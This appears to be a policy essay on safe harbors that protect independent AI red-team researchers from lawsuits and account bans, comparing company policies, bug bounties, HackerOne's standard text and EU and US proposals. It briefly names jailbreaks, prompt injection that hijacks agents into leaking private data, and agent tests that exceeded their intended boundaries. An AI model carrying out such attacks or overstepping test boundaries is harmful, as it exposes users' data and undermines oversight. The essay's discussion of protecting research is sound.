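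If a researcher hasn't registered her study, the company finds no matching form and can suspend her. Longpre and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that anyone suspended during public interest research should be able to appeal, but the appendix describes an appeal only for people who registered. Even if the company heard her case, she would have to show her intent with whatever notes and emails she had kept.

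Now suppose she registered before sending the first prompt. Her form gives her name, her API key, her supervisor, and a university email address and web page. It also says that between February and April she will ask about self-harm, which the usage policy forbids. When the filter flags her account in March, the company matches her API key to the form, checks her affiliation, and finds that the university email address and web page support it.

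The company then compares the flagged prompts with her plan. Questions about self-harm in March fit the plan, but requests for phishing emails or more self-harm prompts in June would not. Finally, the company looks for signs that she has broken the disclosure policy, for instance by posting a working jailbreak online before reporting it. She reported hers through the platform that holds her registration, so the company can see the report and registration together.

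The researcher passes all the checks, so the company can exempt her from enforcement. It can still suspend her if it has concerns, as long as it then contacts her supervisor or university and explains why. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and the company may ask her department whether it stands by the work. Longpre and colleagues suggest a time limit for appeals, such as 30 days. The procedure doesn't require the company to keep her account open during the appeal, so she could lose a third of her three-month study.

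Registration would make researchers much easier to identify, because the company could start from a dated plan instead of guessing at the purpose of a strange prompt. But the company would still make the first judgment of good faith alone, and Longpre and colleagues describe independent review of the appeal only as an ideal, so their procedure would keep much of the discretion they criticize in existing safe harbors.

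People without institutions would fare worse. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, is the paper's main example of the problem, but its author list gives him no affiliation, so he would fail the first check. The authors recommend recognizing universities and other organizations with a record of trusted research, including the nonprofit EleutherAI and the African research community Masakhane. An independent artist might find a sponsor at one of these organizations, but that again favors people with connections. The legal safe harbor has no affiliation test, so someone like Southen could be safe from a lawsuit and still lose his account.

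### Wider access and riskier tests

OpenAI (2026) reported in August that tests by two of its outside partners had gone beyond their intended boundaries. Klyman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "safety testing does not entail additional safety risks", partly because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. That claim no longer holds for all testing. But the incidents involved cybersecurity tests of AI agents with reduced safeguards. Such tests are very different from a student typing questions into a public chatbot, so the incidents are weak evidence against promising not to ban the student.

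They are a better reason for caution about giving many more people agents or less restricted models to test. The UK government's AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own incident, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its evaluation work. Many university labs would struggle to do the same.

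The 2024 proposal requires researchers to stay in scope and not disrupt systems, which is reasonable when a person decides what to type. But an agent can break that rule without the tester intending it, and an honest tester might then lose all protection. A safe harbor for tests involving agents would need to specify the required precautions and cover testers who took them and reported the accident quickly.

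Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal needs "more robust engagement with counterarguments" and more empirical study of its trade-offs. To measure those trade-offs properly, researchers would need a company to adopt both protections and publish how many researchers it reinstated and how many attackers it mistook for researchers. Klyman and colleagues reported in June 2024 that some companies supported the idea but many legal teams were wary of it. Several companies had indicated they would not change their policies until the government made them.

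## Protections that do not depend on joining a program

Some developers have voluntarily promised not to sue outside testers, who don't have to apply to a program to benefit. Most of these promises cover conventional security research and either are vague about jailbreaks or don't mention them. They reduce the risk of a civil suit by the company that makes them, but they do not bind prosecutors, and they generally leave the company free to close accounts. A standard text that many companies adopt could be clearer and broader, but only a law could protect researchers from a company that refuses to promise anything.

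### What four companies promise

In early 2024, OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include "academic model safety research". As of June 2026, its vulnerability disclosure policy contained neither that phrase nor any promise about lawsuits. The policy refers researchers to the rules of the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. According to the 2025 report on OpenAI from Stanford CRFM, OpenAI promises in those rules not to threaten or sue anyone who "makes a good faith effort to comply" with them.

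That sentence helps researchers because it does not make OpenAI the only judge of good faith, but its scope is unclear. The Stanford scorers could not tell whether it covered problems with a model's behavior, because the section on model issues partly contradicted the list of what researchers may test. OpenAI told them that jailbreak prompts were out of scope. The rules also require researchers to keep their findings confidential until OpenAI authorizes disclosure, so an academic who publishes without permission might lose the protection. Longpre and colleagues had proposed a fixed period of confidentiality, usually 90 days.

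Anthropic's policy is clearer but offers red teamers less protection. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company's promise to take no legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to find and disclose vulnerabilities. Anthropic decides who qualifies "in our sole determination", and the policy excludes model testing and content issues. The promise may therefore protect someone who finds a security flaw in Anthropic's login system, but it doesn't cover someone who jailbreaks Claude. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic also expects people to test "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability, which might reasonably worry an academic who also wants a publishable result.

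The index recorded even less protection at Google and Meta. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* found an acceptable use policy for approved members of the Google Researcher Program but no general safe harbor. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* found no disclosure. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that Meta protected security research at its own discretion, so the later entry could mean that Meta withdrew this protection or simply did not report it.

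| Company | Promise not to sue | Covers jailbreak research? | Who judges good faith? | Index point for safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For people who follow its bug bounty rules | Unclear | Not specified | 1 |
| Anthropic | For security research | No | Anthropic alone | 1 |
| Google | No general promise | No | Not applicable | 0 |
| Meta | None disclosed | None disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

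The last column comes from the 2025 transparency index by Wan and colleagues and measures disclosure, so a developer can earn the point without protecting researchers. The developer has to disclose "whether it has a policy committing it to not pursue legal action" against outside evaluators who do good-faith research. According to the scoring notes, the policy should cover AI flaws as well as software vulnerabilities, and should depend on how researchers behave rather than on the company's sole discretion. But a company can also earn the point by clearly describing its protections "or lack thereof".

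Anthropic earned the point even though its policy fails both substantive tests, because the company had made clear that model testing was excluded. OpenAI earned its point even though the scorers found part of its policy unclear. The score therefore measures how open a company is about its policy's limits, though not very consistently. A company could also earn the point while banning every red teamer it detects, since the indicator covers only legal action.

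A high overall score in the index is no better guide to what a company protects. IBM came first, with 95 points out of 100, and has a separate safe harbor policy (IBM, 2025). The policy protects "Good Faith Security Research", which it defines as testing or investigating a security flaw or vulnerability. The definition is worded almost the same as the one in the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, and it leaves the same doubt about whether it covers someone who tests a model for racist stereotypes.

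### Bug bounties and the jailbreaks they exclude

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause harm even if they are not security vulnerabilities. Much of it concerns agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf. OpenAI (2026) invites reports of attacks in which text from an outsider hijacks someone's agent and makes it leak private data, as long as the attack works at least half the time. Researchers can also report outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways to evade account suspensions and bans.

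If a test involves the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, the researcher must comply with the terms of any third party involved. OpenAI cannot waive another company's rules, so a researcher testing an agent across several services may need permission from each.

Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's examples are prompts that make a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine, but the exclusion also covers much more serious jailbreaks. OpenAI handles those through occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in GPT-5, and researchers have to apply to take part.

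OpenAI may make an exception for flaws that create "direct paths to user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The hypothetical student who got a chatbot to describe self-harm methods to distressed teenagers could make a good case that her finding meets the first condition. The second would be harder to meet, because there may be no discrete fix for a model that gives dangerous answers to hundreds of differently worded questions. OpenAI also decides case by case, so she could not be sure when she started that her work would qualify.

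OpenAI has used similar reasoning since it launched its first bounty in 2023. TechTarget reported that the rules put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless it also had a verifiable effect on security. OpenAI explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs". This is a fair reason not to pay for jailbreaks, because unlike patching a broken login page, training a model to refuse one phrasing may leave thousands of others that work.

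According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the new program follows the same rules as OpenAI's security bounty, with some additions, so the security bounty's promise not to sue presumably carries over. But when a company attaches its safe harbor to a bounty, it tends to protect only tests for the flaws it wants to pay for. OpenAI could keep the payments narrow and still promise not to sue or ban anyone who tests its models in good faith.

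OpenAI's safety program pays up to $7,500 for reports of severe, consistently reproducible problems that include clear suggestions for fixing them, and OpenAI decides the amount. The company's security bounty had rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. When OpenAI announced the safety program, it did not promise to leave participants' accounts open. This is a problem for anyone testing ban evasion, because they presumably have to be banned first.

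Google's and Meta's bug bounties also cover AI products. Anthropic runs one on HackerOne's platform for flaws in the safeguards that prevent misuse of its models, which is much closer to what red teamers do. Stanford CRFM gave Anthropic no point for it because the terms were not public, so an outsider cannot check what the bounty permits or what happens to someone who goes slightly beyond it.

### HackerOne's shared text

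HackerOne, which runs bounty and disclosure programs for other organizations, published a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. Any of its customers can adopt it. Unlike most company promises, it explicitly covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and tests for unintended outputs. An organization that adopts it makes four commitments, as HackerOne (2026) describes them:

- It recognizes good-faith AI research as authorized. This matters beyond the company's own promise because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on authorization. A prosecutor would find it harder to argue that a tester broke in if the system's owner had publicly invited the test, though the statement does not bind the prosecutor.
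- It refrains from legal action, which removes the risk of a lawsuit by that organization.
- It grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. A red teamer needs this because the test itself may breach the contract. The word "limited" leaves room for argument about which terms still apply.
- It supports researchers if someone else makes a claim against them over authorized research. HackerOne does not say that this includes paying for a lawyer.

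None of this is a technical safe harbor. An exemption from the terms would remove an obvious reason for closing an account, but neither HackerOne's announcement nor its guide mentions keeping accounts open or restoring them after a mistaken ban. An automated filter could still suspend a tester's account even if the company has promised not to sue.

The guide is better on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne recommends that the organization not decide unilaterally but try to reach agreement with the researcher, and that both look to best practices and standards if they cannot agree. HackerOne also argues that protection should apply from the start of the research, without the tester first accepting special terms, and that the organization should not withdraw it retroactively. Anthropic's "sole determination" clause is incompatible with the recommendation against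 deciding unilaterally.

Appealing to best practice works better for software than for AI. Stanford HAI observed in 2025 that generative AI lacked well-established norms for disclosing flaws, so a company and a researcher who disagree about a jailbreak may find no accepted standard to settle it. HackerOne's guide does not provide for an independent arbitrator either, so the dispute could end up in court, which the researcher had hoped to avoid.

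The text also protects only tests on systems that the adopting organization owns or controls. If a bank builds a customer service chatbot on Claude and adopts the safe harbor, it can authorize people to attack the chatbot, but it cannot waive Anthropic's rules for the underlying model. Anthropic could still object to the prompts and might suspend the bank's account.

HackerOne has not named any model developer that has adopted its AI safe harbor. Its announcement lists Anthropic as a customer, which means that Anthropic could adopt it, not that it has. OpenAI runs its public bounties on a rival platform, Bugcrowd. CyberScoop asked Anthropic and OpenAI for comment in January and had received no reply by publication. HackerOne switches on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but customers have to opt in to the AI version. After that, only HackerOne's staff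 can switch it off, which makes it a little harder for a customer to withdraw quietly. Adopters display a badge on their program page, so a researcher can check for it before relying on the safe harbor.

HackerOne cites *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) as one of the works behind its framework. In addition to protection from lawsuits, the paper proposes a system for reporting AI flaws. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow common rules of engagement, developers would run broad disclosure programs with legal safe harbors, and shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects.

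The last part, shared reporting, addresses a problem that promises from individual companies cannot solve. A jailbreak written for one model often works on others. A researcher who confirms this on four companies' models is subject to four sets of terms, and a promise from the first company does not protect them if the fourth one sues. Shared reporting would at least let the researcher warn all four companies without personally testing each model.

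### Proposals for Congress

The March 2024 open letter contrasted AI safety research with software security research, which already had company safe harbors, settled disclosure norms and the Justice Department's charging policy. In June 2024, Klyman and colleagues made the case to Congress in a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization. They noted that leading AI companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, and that almost a year later few had kept the pledge.

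The proposal asked Congress for two changes to protect researchers. One would expand a bug bounty that Congress had ordered the Department of Defense to develop for AI models used in its work. The bounty covered only security vulnerabilities, so Klyman and colleagues drafted an amendment to add "unsafe model behaviors". The department's contracts would also have to allow participation in the bounty. This would give people a lawful way to test models that the military uses, but it would not help someone who jailbreaks an ordinary chatbot.

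The other change could help many more people. Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to extend the safe harbor in the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act to generative AI. That safe harbor covered research on social media platforms, but probably not on services such as OpenAI's API. A statute of this kind could bind companies that have made no promise, and Congress could also use it to limit prosecutions. But Klyman and colleagues drafted wording only for the bounty, so their proposal leaves open whether the safe harbor would stop a company from suspending an account.

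### The copyright exemption

Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans circumventing access controls. The Office considers such requests every three years. Klyman and colleagues, Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section all supported this one. Prosecutors rarely ask for limits on a law they might enforce, and their support suggests that they saw little value in using it against good-faith testers.

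The Office refused the exemption in October 2024. It doubted that bypassing a model's guardrails counts as circumvention, and it concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption could not change. It acknowledged that the research was important and suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

The decision hurts researchers less than it seems to. A researcher facing a section 1201 claim can cite the Office's view that a typical jailbreak does not violate the section, although a court could disagree. An exemption would have given firmer protection against such a claim. It would not have affected claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as Klyman and colleagues acknowledged, and a company could still have closed the researcher's account. The Office was right that account bans are mainly a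 problem of platform control, which copyright law is poorly suited to fix.

### Protection from both lawsuits and bans

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed protections for researchers on the condition that they not misuse sensitive information. This is a sensible trade for most red teaming, because a tester who asks a chatbot for dangerous advice does not need to take anyone's data. The condition would also give companies a stated reason to end protection, instead of a general power to decide who is acting in good faith.

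The European Union already has a similar protection for a small group of evaluators. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and not to retaliate against those evaluators by legal or technical means. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service or misuse personal data, and must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

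OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The signatories' promise covers account bans as well as lawsuits, which makes it much stronger than the bug bounty terms. But the companies choose the evaluators, using criteria they publish themselves, so a researcher they reject must still rely on the bug bounty terms.
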